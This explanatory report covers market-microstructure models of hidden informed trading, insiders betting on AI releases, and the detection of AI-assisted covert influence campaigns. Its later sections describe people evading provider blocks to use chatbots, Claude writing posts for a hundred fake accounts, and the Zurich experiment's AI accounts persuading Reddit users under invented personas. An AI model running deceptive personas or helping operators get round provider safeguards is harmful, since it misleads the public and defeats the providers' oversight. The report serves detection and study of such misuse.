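- *The market maker* sees only the total of all orders. It sets the price at its best estimate of v given that total, and supplies or buys whatever shares are needed to balance the orders. Competition keeps its average profit at zero.

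The two random quantities are independent, and each follows a bell curve. The informed trader cares only about its average profit and must choose its order, x, before it knows the price or the noise traders' orders.

### One round of trading

Suppose the market maker raises the price by λ dollars for each share of net buying. This λ is the price impact per share. A trader who orders x shares expects to pay p0 + λx for each of them, so its expected profit is:

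x·(v − p0 − λx)

The profit is largest when x = (v − p0)/(2λ). An order of this size moves the price, on average, halfway from p0 to v. Buying more would reduce the profit, because raising the price of the whole order would cost more than the extra units would earn.

The market maker knows that the trader reasons this way. Let β = 1/(2λ) be the number of shares the trader buys for each dollar of difference between v and p0. The best estimate of v then rises with the total order at a rate equal to the covariance of the two, divided by the variance of the total:

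λ = βσv² / (β²σv² + σu²)

Substituting 1/(2λ) for β gives the solution:

- Price impact: λ = σv/(2σu)
- The trader's order: x = (v − p0)·σu/σv
- Expected profit, averaged over all values of v: σuσv/2

If σv is $10 and σu is 100,000 shares, each 10,000 shares of net buying raise the price by 50 cents. The table shows the expected results of different order sizes for a trader who knows that the share is worth $10 more than its price.

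| Shares bought | Average rise in price | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $2.50 | $375,000 |
| 100,000 | $5.00 | $500,000 |
| 150,000 | $7.50 | $375,000 |
| 200,000 | $10.00 | $0 |

The actual profit depends on the noise traders' orders. If they sell 100,000 shares, the total order is zero, the price stays where it was and the trader makes $1 million. If they buy 100,000, the price rises by the full $10 and the trader makes nothing. About 16% of the time they buy more than that, and the trader loses money despite being right. Since the market maker breaks even on average, the trader's expected profit equals the noise traders' expected loss.

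In equilibrium the trader's orders vary exactly as much as the noise traders' do, so the market maker attributes half of any total to the informed trader. When it sees net buying of 100,000 shares, it guesses that the informed trader bought 50,000 and raises the price by $5. The variance of its beliefs about v falls by half, from 100 to 50, which lowers the standard deviation from $10 to about $7.

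### Continuous trading and the value of noise

A trader who can act repeatedly has a reason to trade less at first, because each order worsens the prices it will get later. Kyle shows that as the time between rounds approaches zero, the trader releases its information at a constant rate, so the variance of the market maker's estimate has fallen by half midway through the trading period. In the example, the market maker's typical error falls to $5 after three-quarters of the period and $1 after 99% of it, and the price equals v by the end.

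At any moment the informed trader's orders are tiny compared with the noise. But they keep pushing the price towards v, so their effect accumulates, while the noise traders' orders push it in no consistent direction.

Expected profit doubles to σuσv, or $1 million in the example, where σu now covers the noise over the whole period. For a trader who knows that the share is worth $10 more, half of this comes from buying as the price climbs, at an average of $5 below the final value. The other half comes from buying underpriced shares or selling overpriced ones whenever noise traders push the price away from v. The trader would earn this second $500,000 even if it privately knew only that the current price was exactly right.

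Noise is therefore valuable to the trader, and Kyle calls it camouflage. If σu doubles to 200,000 shares in the one-round example, the market maker raises the price half as much for each share, so the trader buys 200,000 shares and expects to make $1 million. But the price still rises by $5 on average, and the market maker's uncertainty still falls by half. With continuous trading, the price still reaches v by the end. More noise doesn't make the price reveal less, because the trader buys proportionally more shares.

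Kyle points out that this would not hold for a risk-averse trader, who would not double its order when the noise doubled and so would leave some of the extra cover unused. A trader that ran out of money would do the same. A longer trading period also supplies more noise, but profit again grows only with the square root of time, so four weeks of trading bring only twice the profit of one.

### What the price leaves hidden

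The final price reveals the share's value, v, but not the informed trader's identity, because the market maker never sees that trader's order separately. It also doesn't reveal how the trader learned v, since v is the same whether it came from a satellite model or a stolen memo. In a real market, brokers know their clients and keep records of their orders, which investigators can use to try to identify the trader.

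A private AI capability also breaks Kyle's assumption that the market maker knows σv, and so knows how large an advantage an informed trader typically has. Suppose the market maker believes that σv is $5 when a secret forecasting model has raised it to $10. It will then set λ too low. A trader who knows that the share is worth $10 more will buy 200,000 shares and expect to make $1 million in one round, twice what it would make against a market maker that knew the true σv.

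This extra profit lasts only while the market maker is mistaken. Over many such events, the total order would have two and a half times the variance that the market maker expected. If it keeps records, it will conclude that somebody knows more than it thought and will charge more for each share. It will have learned something about the capability, but not who has it or how it works.

In many real markets, dealers quote separate buying and selling prices and see orders one at a time, whereas dealers in Kyle's model see only the total. *Price and information dynamics in financial markets* (Vives, 2009) reports that later work found similar results for both arrangements when uninformed orders are small and frequent. When orders arrive one at a time, the informed trader hides by sometimes waiting instead of by splitting its orders.

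### Rivals with the same knowledge

Trading slowly to protect private information makes sense only if nobody else will take the profit first. *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* (Holden and Subrahmanyam, 1992) models several traders with the same private information, who compete aggressively and reveal most of it very quickly. As the time between trading rounds approaches zero, they reveal all of it immediately.

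The effect appears even in a single round, though it is smaller. The table shows the earlier example with different numbers of traders who all know v.

| Traders who know v | Variance removed | Expected profit of each | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | 67% | $236,000 | $471,000 |
| 4 | 80% | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| 10 | 91% | $29,000 | $287,000 |

Each trader ignores the harm its buying does to the others, so together they buy more than a single trader would. Vives adds that risk-averse traders trade even faster, because they want to finish before the price can move against them.

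Traders with different pieces of information may instead hold back. A trader who already holds one piece can learn more from the total order than the market maker can, so trading aggressively helps rivals most. Vives describes the result as a waiting game in which each trader hopes another will reveal something first.

Two developers whose models use the same public data would probably reach similar forecasts and race to trade on them. If each model also had private data, its developer would have more reason to wait. Employees of the same company can race too. If ten of them know about a coming product, any who suspects the others of trading has a reason to trade quickly.

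### When the trader must disclose its trades

In the United States, managers, officers and large shareholders must report their trades in their own company's shares. *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades* (Huddart, Hughes and Levine, 2001) examines how such a rule affects the trader in Kyle's model. If the trader kept following Kyle's formula, its first report would reveal all its private information, because anyone who knows x and β can calculate v.

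The trader therefore adds a random amount to every order except the last. Without disclosure, this would only move its orders away from the most profitable size. When trades are disclosed, a bad order can also help the trader later. For example, if it knows good news but happens to sell, it loses money on the sale, but the report of the sale lowers the price at which it can buy later. In equilibrium the loss and the later gain cancel exactly, so the trader is willing to choose the amount at random.

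Such a trader will sometimes trade against its own knowledge. In a two-round version of the example, with 100,000 shares of noise in each round, a trader who knows that the share is worth $10 more would sell in the first round about 16% of the time. A single report is therefore weak evidence of what the trader believes. The rule still hurts the trader overall, as the figures for the same two rounds show.

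| | No disclosure | Disclosure after each round |
|---|---|---|
| Variance removed after round one | 31% | 50% |
| Variance removed after round two | 65% | 100% |
| Expected profit | $878,000 | $707,000 |

Disclosure reduces the informed trader's expected profit by more as the number of trading rounds grows. When trading is almost continuous, the trader expects to make half as much as the trader in Kyle's model.

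### When new information keeps arriving

Kyle's trader learns only one fact, while an AI model could make a new forecast every week. In *Kyle Meets Friedman*, Yan, Yang and colleagues study a trader who keeps receiving information about the same asset and must disclose each trade. They prove that this trader's problem is the same as that of a consumer who can save but cannot borrow. The trader's information corresponds to the consumer's income, and letting some of it into the price corresponds to spending.

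The profit from a round rises with the square root of the information used in it, so the trader does best by spreading its use evenly. Suppose 70% of the information arrives before the first of two rounds and 30% before the second. The trader uses 50% in each round and randomises its first order to hide the part it saves. If only 30% arrives before the first round, the trader uses all of it in that round, because it does not yet have the rest. It does not randomise its order because it has nothing left to hide. With the numbers used above, the expected profit is $707,000 in the first case and $692,000 in the second, so the order of arrival matters little here. A trader who is unsure how much it will learn later saves more information, just as a consumer with an uncertain income saves more money.

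The trader in this model loses nothing by saving its information, because the information stays secret until the last round. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, its persistence is 1. Vives describes a different model, by Chau and Vayanos, in which a trader receives new information every period and prefers to profit early, perhaps because the information may leak or go out of date. That trader reveals its information faster as trading becomes more frequent, until the price reflects nearly everything the trader knows.

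Either result could apply to a developer with a forecasting model, depending on how soon its forecasts expire.

### Trading on an invention's effects

Besides its model's forecasts, a developer also knows that the model exists. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) makes the general point with Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years trying to enforce the patent, largely without success. Whitney was the first to know that cleaning cotton was about to become much cheaper. He could have speculated in cotton, in land that could grow it, or in the firms that would store and ship it, but apparently he did not.

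In Hirshleifer's numerical example, a person with wealth of 200 privately learns which of two futures will occur. Claims that pay out in that future cost 0.30 each and will cost 0.50 once everyone knows. If the person spends all 200 on these claims, the holding will be worth 333 when the news becomes public. After buying, this person, like Halden, has good reason to want the news out.

An insider at a frontier developer could similarly sell shares in companies whose products a coming model will replace, and buy shares in companies that supply its chips or electricity. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for 42 days before its announcement, which would have been long enough to build up such positions. The release would reveal the model whether or not anyone had traded, so the insider does not need the capability to stay secret for years. But anyone who both trades and controls the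 release date has a reason to choose that date for private gain.

Hirshleifer names several limits on an inventor's profit. The inventor may have little money to invest, and selling the information instead is difficult because anyone can claim to know the future and buyers will want proof. His example also assumes that one person's purchases hardly affect prices, which is reasonable for somebody with modest savings. A frontier developer, however, has enough capital to reach the point in Kyle's model where buying more reduces its profit. Lack of money is therefore more likely to limit an employee, while price impact is more likely to limit the company.

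A trader who spreads trades over many companies moves each share price less. In ten markets like the one in the example, the trader could expect to make $5 million in a single round if the market makers did not compare orders. If they did, they could learn more from the pattern than from any one price. A fall in one software company's shares can have many causes, but if twenty such companies fall while chip makers rise, an observer may guess that somebody has seen a new model.

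The profit also need not match the importance of the invention. In Hirshleifer's example, a minor change in locomotive design leads planners to choose a different route for a railway, which drastically changes land prices. Likewise, a modest AI model that does the work of a company's only product could halve that company's share price, while a model that proves a famous theorem might not move any price.

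Even a correct forecast of the technology can lead to a bad trade. Whitney could not be sure that cotton would become cheaper, because many other things affected its price. An insider who sells a software company's shares before a release may see their price rise because investors expect the new model to cut the company's costs.

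## How have traders with a private edge been found out?

An AI developer's staff know when its next model will come out, and they can bet on the date on prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens. In February 2026 WIRED reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on such markets. OpenAI did not disclose the employee's name or trades, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes the WIRED report.

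Outsiders had already noticed suspicious bets on OpenAI. Polymarket records trades on a blockchain, a public ledger that shows accounts, called wallets, but not their owners' names. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, used this ledger to flag 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. It considered each wallet's age and trading history, and the size of the bet.

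In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return. They made more than $16,000 and never bet from that wallet again. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser in 2025, 13 wallets with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* reported that four accounts together made over $13,000 that December by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th.

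### Why suspicious bets can be innocent

Each of these signals has an innocent explanation. A product launch attracts new customers to a betting site, and some of them will win once and leave. The 13 wallets could have belonged to one insider, to several colleagues or to strangers who had read the same rumour. Some trading bots look for suspected insider bets that their users can copy, so one insider's bet can produce a cluster of bets by people with no inside information. To judge whether the 13 wallets were suspicious, one would also need to know how many new wallets had bet on the wrong date.

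The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) avoids this last problem by counting losing bets too. It covers all 435,672 markets that Polymarket settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. The study defines a longshot bet as at least $2,500 staked from one wallet within an hour, at an average price of 35 cents or less. Only 14% of the 66,425 longshot bets won, but in military and defence markets 52% did, although the prices implied a win rate of no more than 35%.

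The study also compares political markets by who decides the outcome. When a group such as an army or a central bank decides, many of its staff may learn of the decision early, whereas few people can know how millions will vote.

| Who decides the outcome | Longshot bets | Share that won | Wallets that won at least 90% of their longshot bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 11,438 | 23.5% | 11% |
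| One politician | 422 | 14.7% | 14% |
| A group or institution | 8,658 | 27.6% | 18% |

Judging by the last column, an investigator who took a near-perfect record as a sign of inside information would often be wrong. If 11% of wallets would achieve such a record without inside information, which is the rate in markets decided by the public, then about 11 of every 18 near-perfect wallets in the group markets are innocent. Many of them may have made a single lucky bet. The 11% baseline is uncertain because campaign staff with private polls have bet on elections.

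Markets on military action provide stronger evidence, especially when bettors also got the timing right. Before the American strike on Iran on 21 June 2025, eight wallets placed winning longshot bets on its date and made $1.8 million between them. Four of them had bought almost only winning contracts and held nearly all of them to the end, whereas people who are guessing often sell once the price rises. However, that one strike decided the markets for Saturday, Sunday and Monday, so the 52% success rate rests on fewer independent events than the number of bets suggests.

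### Investigations and charges

Polymarket once welcomed informed bettors. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* quotes Polymarket's chief executive praising the "financial incentive to divulge information to the market". In 2026 the exchanges and prosecutors began to pursue informed bettors.

Kalshi, which checks its customers' identities, caught a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast. He had traded only about $4,000 on markets about MrBeast's videos, but with "near-perfect" success, Fortune (2026) reported. Kalshi fined him $20,000 and suspended him for two years, and his employer fired him.

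In May, prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer, with using inside information to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket under the name "AlphaRaccoon", according to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, a press release from the US Attorney's Office in Manhattan. He allegedly knew which people would top Google's 2025 list of popular searches. WCBI's *Google employee charged with using confidential search data to make $1.2 million* (2026) describes evidence that only Google could supply, which allegedly shows that he placed new bets as the company's internal figures changed. The FBI traced the account's cryptocurrency payments. Polymarket said its monitoring had flagged the trader, according to Securities Docket's *SDNY, CFTC Charge Google Employee With Insider Trading on Polymarket*. In September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to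 Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). That month a KPMG employee also reportedly faced charges over bets on companies the firm audited (Tupikova, 2026, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*).

The first of these prosecutions was of a soldier, Gannon Ken Van Dyke. He allegedly opened a Polymarket account on 26 December 2025 and bet on the fall of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. American forces captured Maduro eight days later. Prosecutors say Van Dyke knew of the operation and made more than $400,000. On 26 October 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the case (Legal 500, *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed*, 2026). On 1 December the judge was still considering whether he could cite other people's bets on the capture as evidence that he had not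 thought he was breaking the law (Brush, *Judge In Maduro Raid Case Mulls If Other Wagers Relevant*, 2026).

Few alerts lead to a referral to regulators. Polymarket's head of investigations said that election monitoring produced hundreds of alerts a day for a team of 16, according to KJZZ's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026). The company had investigated dozens of election bets by late October 2026, and a person familiar with the work said it had referred at least two cases to the federal regulator.

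An accurate forecaster can look much like an insider. *Trading On Integrity* (2026), from the law firm Katten, says that prediction markets must ask whether a trader merely forecast an event or knew, controlled or influenced the outcome. It also says that the main American rule depends on a breach of duty or on deception, so it may not cover every kind of advance knowledge. A company that bets on its own model's forecasts may have broken no duty, but it might have to reveal the model to prove that it had no informant.

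### Jane Street's options trades in India

Jane Street, an American trading firm, exposed details of a secret strategy by suing to protect it. In April 2024 it sued Millennium, a hedge fund, and two traders who had left Jane Street to work there, accusing them of taking the strategy. The defendants denied it. Jane Street had kept the details out of its public complaint, but a lawyer said at a hearing that the strategy involved options in India. The public also learned that the strategy had earned about $1 billion in 2023. Jane Street claimed that its profits from the strategy had fallen by about half in March 2024, after Millennium began to compete. The two sides settled that December.

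By then, Indian officials were looking at the trades. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the market regulator, said press reports about the lawsuit had prompted its first examination. Jane Street's lawyer has pointed to another cause, telling a tribunal that a hedge fund based in the United Arab Emirates had complained to SEBI and met one of its senior officials, according to Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case*.

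In July 2025 India's market regulator, SEBI, issued an interim order accusing Jane Street of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares. The firm allegedly bought large amounts of the shares and futures (contracts to trade at a set price later) to hold the index up, while building much larger positions in options that would gain when the index fell. It then sold what it had bought, which SEBI says helped push the index down.

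According to SEBI figures reported in The New Indian Express' *SAT postpones Jane Street hearing to Feb '25* (2026), Jane Street made 443.6 billion rupees on index options and lost 76.9 billion on shares and futures from January 2023 to March 2025, for a net profit of 366.7 billion. SEBI considers 48.4 billion rupees of the gains, or about $567 million, unlawful, and sees the losses on shares and futures as the cost of moving the index. Jane Street says it was doing ordinary index arbitrage, buying where something is cheap and selling where it is expensive. Arbitrage can also produce a loss on one side and a larger gain on the other, so the totals are consistent with both explanations.

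In late 2024, the National Stock Exchange and SEBI's own surveillance department each found no evidence that Jane Street had moved the index to benefit its options, according to Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October*. But their reviews covered only 16 and 17 of the 27 months that SEBI later examined. Jane Street wants SEBI to hand over more documents, including order records that identify the other side of each trade. SEBI says that it has shared everything it relied on, and that the other traders' identities don't matter because it has not accused them of collusion.

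SEBI lifted its trading ban on 21 July 2025, after Jane Street deposited the disputed money (The Telegraph India, *SAT halts Jane Street hearing, seeks Sebi’s reply on withheld documents*). The firm still denied manipulation before the tribunal in October 2026 (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). Later that month the tribunal reserved its decision on the withheld documents, and SEBI said the case was still at the investigative stage (Business Standard, *Jane Street appeal*). There has been no final ruling on manipulation.

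The strategy was still useful for a while after people heard of it. SEBI's list of suspect trading days runs to May 2025, more than a year after the hearing. A rival, which allegedly had the method, cut into the profits within weeks, but the regulator took well over a year to stop the trading.

### How prices and publication reveal an edge

Jane Street's losses to a competitor are only its own claim, but researchers have measured how much large orders move prices. In Kyle's model the price moves in proportion to the order. In practice it moves roughly with the square root of the order's size:

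price move ≈ Y·σ·√(Q/V)

Here Q is the size of the whole order, V is the market's daily volume, σ is the typical daily price change and Y is a constant near 1. If σ is 2% and Y is 1, an order for 1% of the daily volume moves the price by about 0.2%, and an order for 4% moves it by about 0.4%. A trader who cuts an order by three-quarters therefore only halves its effect on the price.

Sato and Kanazawa tested this relation on eight years of records from the Tokyo Stock Exchange, which let them follow every account. The price move grew with the square root of the order's size, within the margin of error, for individual shares and for individual traders. In *The "Double" Square-Root Law* (2025), Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues used records from the same exchange to build artificial large orders by shuffling the traders' identities, and these orders followed the same relation. The researchers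 conclude that the effect is essentially mechanical. If so, a watcher who sees a price move of the expected size can infer that someone is buying, but not that the buyer knows anything.

Trading signals have also earned less, on average, after publication. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), McLean and Pontiff studied 97 published signals for choosing shares. Compared with the period that the original researchers had studied, average returns were 26% lower between the end of that period and publication, and 58% lower after publication. The first fall is an upper limit on how much of the original return was a statistical fluke. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further fall of 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it.

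Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies across the Globe*, extended the test to 241 signals in 39 countries and found a reliable fall in returns after publication only in the United States. This may be because obstacles to trading elsewhere kept investors from using what they had read. Chen and Velikov, in *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies*, found that the average return on 204 signals was only about 0.04% a month after accounting for trading costs and publication.

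These results overstate what rivals would learn from watching a private AI model trade, because a trading record does not explain the method as a published paper does. They also concern fairly simple rules that any fund can apply, whereas a rival who read a description of an AI model might still need years and a lot of computing power to build one.

### Traders nobody has caught

The known cases cannot show what share of informed traders get caught, because they leave out traders who escaped notice. Polymarket's head of investigations told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that her team had always been able to identify who might be behind the trades in the cases it worked on, but this does not cover trades that were never investigated. At least one campaign worker told NPR that they had got around Kalshi's ban on betting by campaign staff.

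The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's totals are useful because they count bets whether or not anyone was caught. The high success rate in military markets suggests more informed betting than the few prosecutions show, though poor prices may explain some of that success. But the study could not detect informed trading outside its definition of a longshot, and share markets do not publish the kind of account-level records it used.

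### Finding the profit, the trader and the method

The traders' profits were the easiest thing to find, at least where somebody had records for each account. Anyone could read Polymarket's ledger, and SEBI could add up Jane Street's gains by type of trade. In an ordinary share market, outsiders see prices and volumes but not who made money.

Finding the trader took longer and usually needed records from several organisations. Spagnuolo's winning bets paid out in December 2025, and prosecutors charged him the following May, after the FBI traced payments. Unusual Whales, which had only the public ledger, could identify suspicious wallets but not their owners. In Jane Street's case, the exchange knew the trader's identity all along.

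Some kinds of edge were harder to trace to a method than others. Once investigators had identified an insider, they could check what information that person had access to at work. Jane Street's method stayed private until former employees and a lawsuit revealed it, and officials who studied its trades still disagreed about what the firm had been doing. An AI forecasting model would be even harder to infer from trades, since an investigator who noticed its success would probably look for an informant first.

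## How were covert influence campaigns that used commercial AI detected?

A covert influence campaign has to publish its messages, and if it writes them with a commercial AI model, the company that runs the model has a record of the prompts and the accounts that sent them. Social media platforms can see what each account posts, when it was opened and where it connects from. Journalists and outside researchers don't have these records, but they can look up who registered a website, check whether an author exists and read leaked documents.

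Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine campaigns that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found seven through its own investigations and learned of the other two from tips, one from the investigative project All Eyes On Wagner and one from OpenAI. An AI provider can catch a campaign while its operators are still choosing targets and writing material, whereas a platform usually sees it only once posts are circulating. But the provider cannot see what happens to the material after it leaves the chatbot, so Anthropic relied on public reporting and other companies' data for that.

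### Clues in the provider's records

Several operators revealed their campaigns by using a chatbot for office work. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to edit a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead with other tools. OpenAI's investigators then found a hashtag from the status report on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv. The user's other reports described a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese Communist Party, with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models running on the operators' own computers.

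A Russian group made a similar mistake, and its paperwork exposed it. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, calls the group's campaign Dark Clark, after Mia Clark, an invented woman who supposedly ran a research centre in Latin America. The group mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for its superiors, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the centre's local employees wrote much of its published research themselves, apparently without knowing that they worked for Russians. Searching that research for signs of AI would therefore have turned up little.

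Other operators told the chatbot who they were. Three Iranian users got around Anthropic's block on access from Iran, then repeatedly named their institutions, locations and roles in conversation. Someone in rural Bangladesh ran a campaign through 29 Claude accounts with a program called "fake_news_3.py", which produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories.

Providers also search for misuse systematically. In April 2025 Anthropic reported that it had banned an influence-for-hire service that had used Claude to run more than a hundred social media accounts for paying clients. Claude wrote the posts and decided when each account should like, share or comment. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) attributes the detection to software that summarises large numbers of conversations and to classifiers, programs that check requests and replies for signs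 of harm.

A ban does not necessarily end a campaign. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that had returned to ChatGPT after OpenAI exposed it a year earlier. The operation was also making videos with other companies' AI tools.

### Clues on platforms and websites

Some campaigns left enough public evidence to make an outsider suspicious. On 11 September 2025, supposedly independent news sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Anthropic traced about 70 such sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, which had registered them within ten weeks and run them all on the same hosting. Most of the roughly 250 accounts that commented on the articles had been opened in June and July 2025. These patterns were publicly visible, but Anthropic could also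 link the sites to a single Claude user.

Invented people and institutions often fail simple checks:

- Ervin B. Hoskins called himself an American freelance writer, but Instagram's own information showed that his account was in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). He was one of seven fake journalists in an Iranian campaign that OpenAI named Bogus Bylines.
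- Dr Manuel Godsin, who wrote pro-Russian commentary for African news sites, claimed a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or Norway's national research archive, and his photograph matched that of a law student in St Petersburg.
- The International Burke Institute claimed to be a community of experts based in Israel. When OpenAI's investigators, in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), checked 36 of its articles, they found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. UNICEF denied being its partner, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*.

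Leaks revealed two operations that no provider had reported. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. The documents outlined a system the company was building to create artificial personas and tailor messages to individual readers. They also listed profiles of 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied collecting data aimed at American officials. The documents did not show whether the company had persuaded anyone.

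The Vanderbilt researchers and Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese non-profit, then looked for similar activity in Taiwan. Republic World's *China Using AI-Generated Social Media Personas To Influence Taiwan Elections* reports that they used a tool that compares the language of people and automated accounts. They found accounts that had posted about food, animals and celebrities before gradually introducing support for Beijing. They found no evidence of the individually targeted messages that GoLaxy had planned.

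The other leak came from the laptop of John Mark Dougan, an American who moved to Russia and runs fake news sites. Someone published his messages and AI prompts through his hacked X account, and he confirmed they were real. Cybernews' *Leak reveals how former US marine tried to trick Claude* quotes a prompt in which Dougan says his operation writes 43,000 articles a month. The operation cost about $23,000 a month, or 53 cents an article. He wanted other companies' chatbots to pick up the articles and repeat their claims, so counting human visitors to his sites would miss part of the intended effect.

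### How far the campaigns spread

Both companies grade campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020, before he joined OpenAI. It measures how far a campaign's material travels:

- *Category 1:* it stays in one community on one platform.
- *Category 2:* it appears on several platforms without spreading beyond its own network on any of them, or reaches several communities on one platform.
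- *Category 3:* it reaches several communities on several platforms.
- *Category 4:* mainstream media carry it.
- *Category 5:* celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it.
- *Category 6:* it leads to a policy response or another concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

OpenAI's first report on covert influence campaigns that used AI, in May 2024, covered five operations (Dark Reading, *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*). None rose above Category 2. The table shows some later cases.

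| Campaign | Report | Accounts or outlets | Audience found | Category | What led investigators to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political posts | Anthropic, September 2026 | One user writing posts in batches of 50 | No real readers | 1 | A tip from OpenAI |
| LKM's news sites | Anthropic, September 2026 | About 70 sites and 320 X accounts | 8,913 articles, most with little engagement | 2 | An investigation of influence operations in the region |
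| Malaysian election platform | Anthropic, September 2026 | About 1,000 X accounts | No spread to real communities | 2 | Anthropic's own detection |
| International Burke Institute | OpenAI, August 2026 | One website and a dozen Telegram channels | Typically 10,000–20,000 subscribers per channel | Low 3 | AI-written posts promoting the institute |
| Fish Food, linked to the Russian network Rybar | OpenAI, February 2026 | Rybar's own accounts and others on X and Telegram | From 57 to over 150,000 views per post in one batch | High 3 | Posts that matched ChatGPT's output |
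| No Bell, which used the name Godsin | OpenAI, February 2026 | Fake news pages on Facebook | About 3,000 followers on one page, plus readers of African news sites | Low 4 | A lead from Meta |
| Radio Lengo Songo, Central African Republic | Anthropic, September 2026 | One radio station | Daily broadcasts, which local news outlets carried | 4 | A tip from All Eyes On Wagner |
| Dark Clark | OpenAI, October 2026 | A research centre; number of accounts undisclosed | Politicians in several countries | 5 | Internal reports written with ChatGPT |

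The campaigns that spread furthest did so through people and organizations that already had an audience. In Peru, the Dark Clark operators said they had posed as a regional education authority and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whom many Poles revile. KJZZ reports that a Peruvian outlet covered one event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering Poland. This was the first campaign that OpenAI rated a 5, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

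Parts of the same campaign can also differ widely in impact. The seven fake Iranian journalists placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen real publications. CoinGape's *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations* reports that OpenAI put these articles in Category 4 and the campaign's social media comments in Category 2.

A post's reach seems to depend less on its wording than on who publishes it. In the Fish Food campaign, a model wrote seven posts from one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X under different accounts. An account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views for its post, while one with 827 followers got 57.

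These categories describe spread, which is easier to observe than changes of mind. A remark by one politician can move a campaign up a category even if no voter changes sides. Follower counts can also mislead. In another case, OpenAI warned that an X account with 17,000 followers had probably belonged to someone else before the operators took it over. The operators' own claims are even less reliable. CNA reports that the Russians asked ChatGPT to find events they could take credit for, and Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* mentions internal reports that used misleading calculations to exaggerate results.

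### The Zurich experiment and the power of AI persuasion

In the best-known test of undisclosed AI persuasion on a real forum, University of Zurich researchers ran AI accounts on r/changemyview between November 2024 and March 2025. People on this part of Reddit post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, and someone whose view changes can award a "delta" to the comment that changed it. The researchers randomly assigned posts to one of three kinds of AI reply. The first used only the post. The second also used the poster's age, sex, politics and other traits, which another model had guessed from their earlier posts. The third came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas.

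The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* reported that the AI replies won deltas three to six times as often as human comments did, and that no user had voiced suspicion that an AI was behind the accounts. The accounts posted more than a thousand comments over about four months. Reddit removed some of them during that time, but the forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them after it ended. The moderators informed the forum's members in April 2025.

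Many members were angry. Nobody had asked for their consent, and the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. Some accounts used invented personal histories, including those of a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers replied that they had checked each comment for harm, and that asking for consent would have made the test unrealistic. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish the paper.

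The result is weaker evidence of political influence than it appears. People on this forum have asked to hear the other side, so they are probably easier to persuade than someone scrolling past a stranger's post. A delta records what a person says that day and may not reflect a lasting change. The paper was also never peer reviewed. The experiment is more useful as evidence about detection, because thousands of people who enjoy picking arguments apart read the comments and did not publicly identify them as AI.

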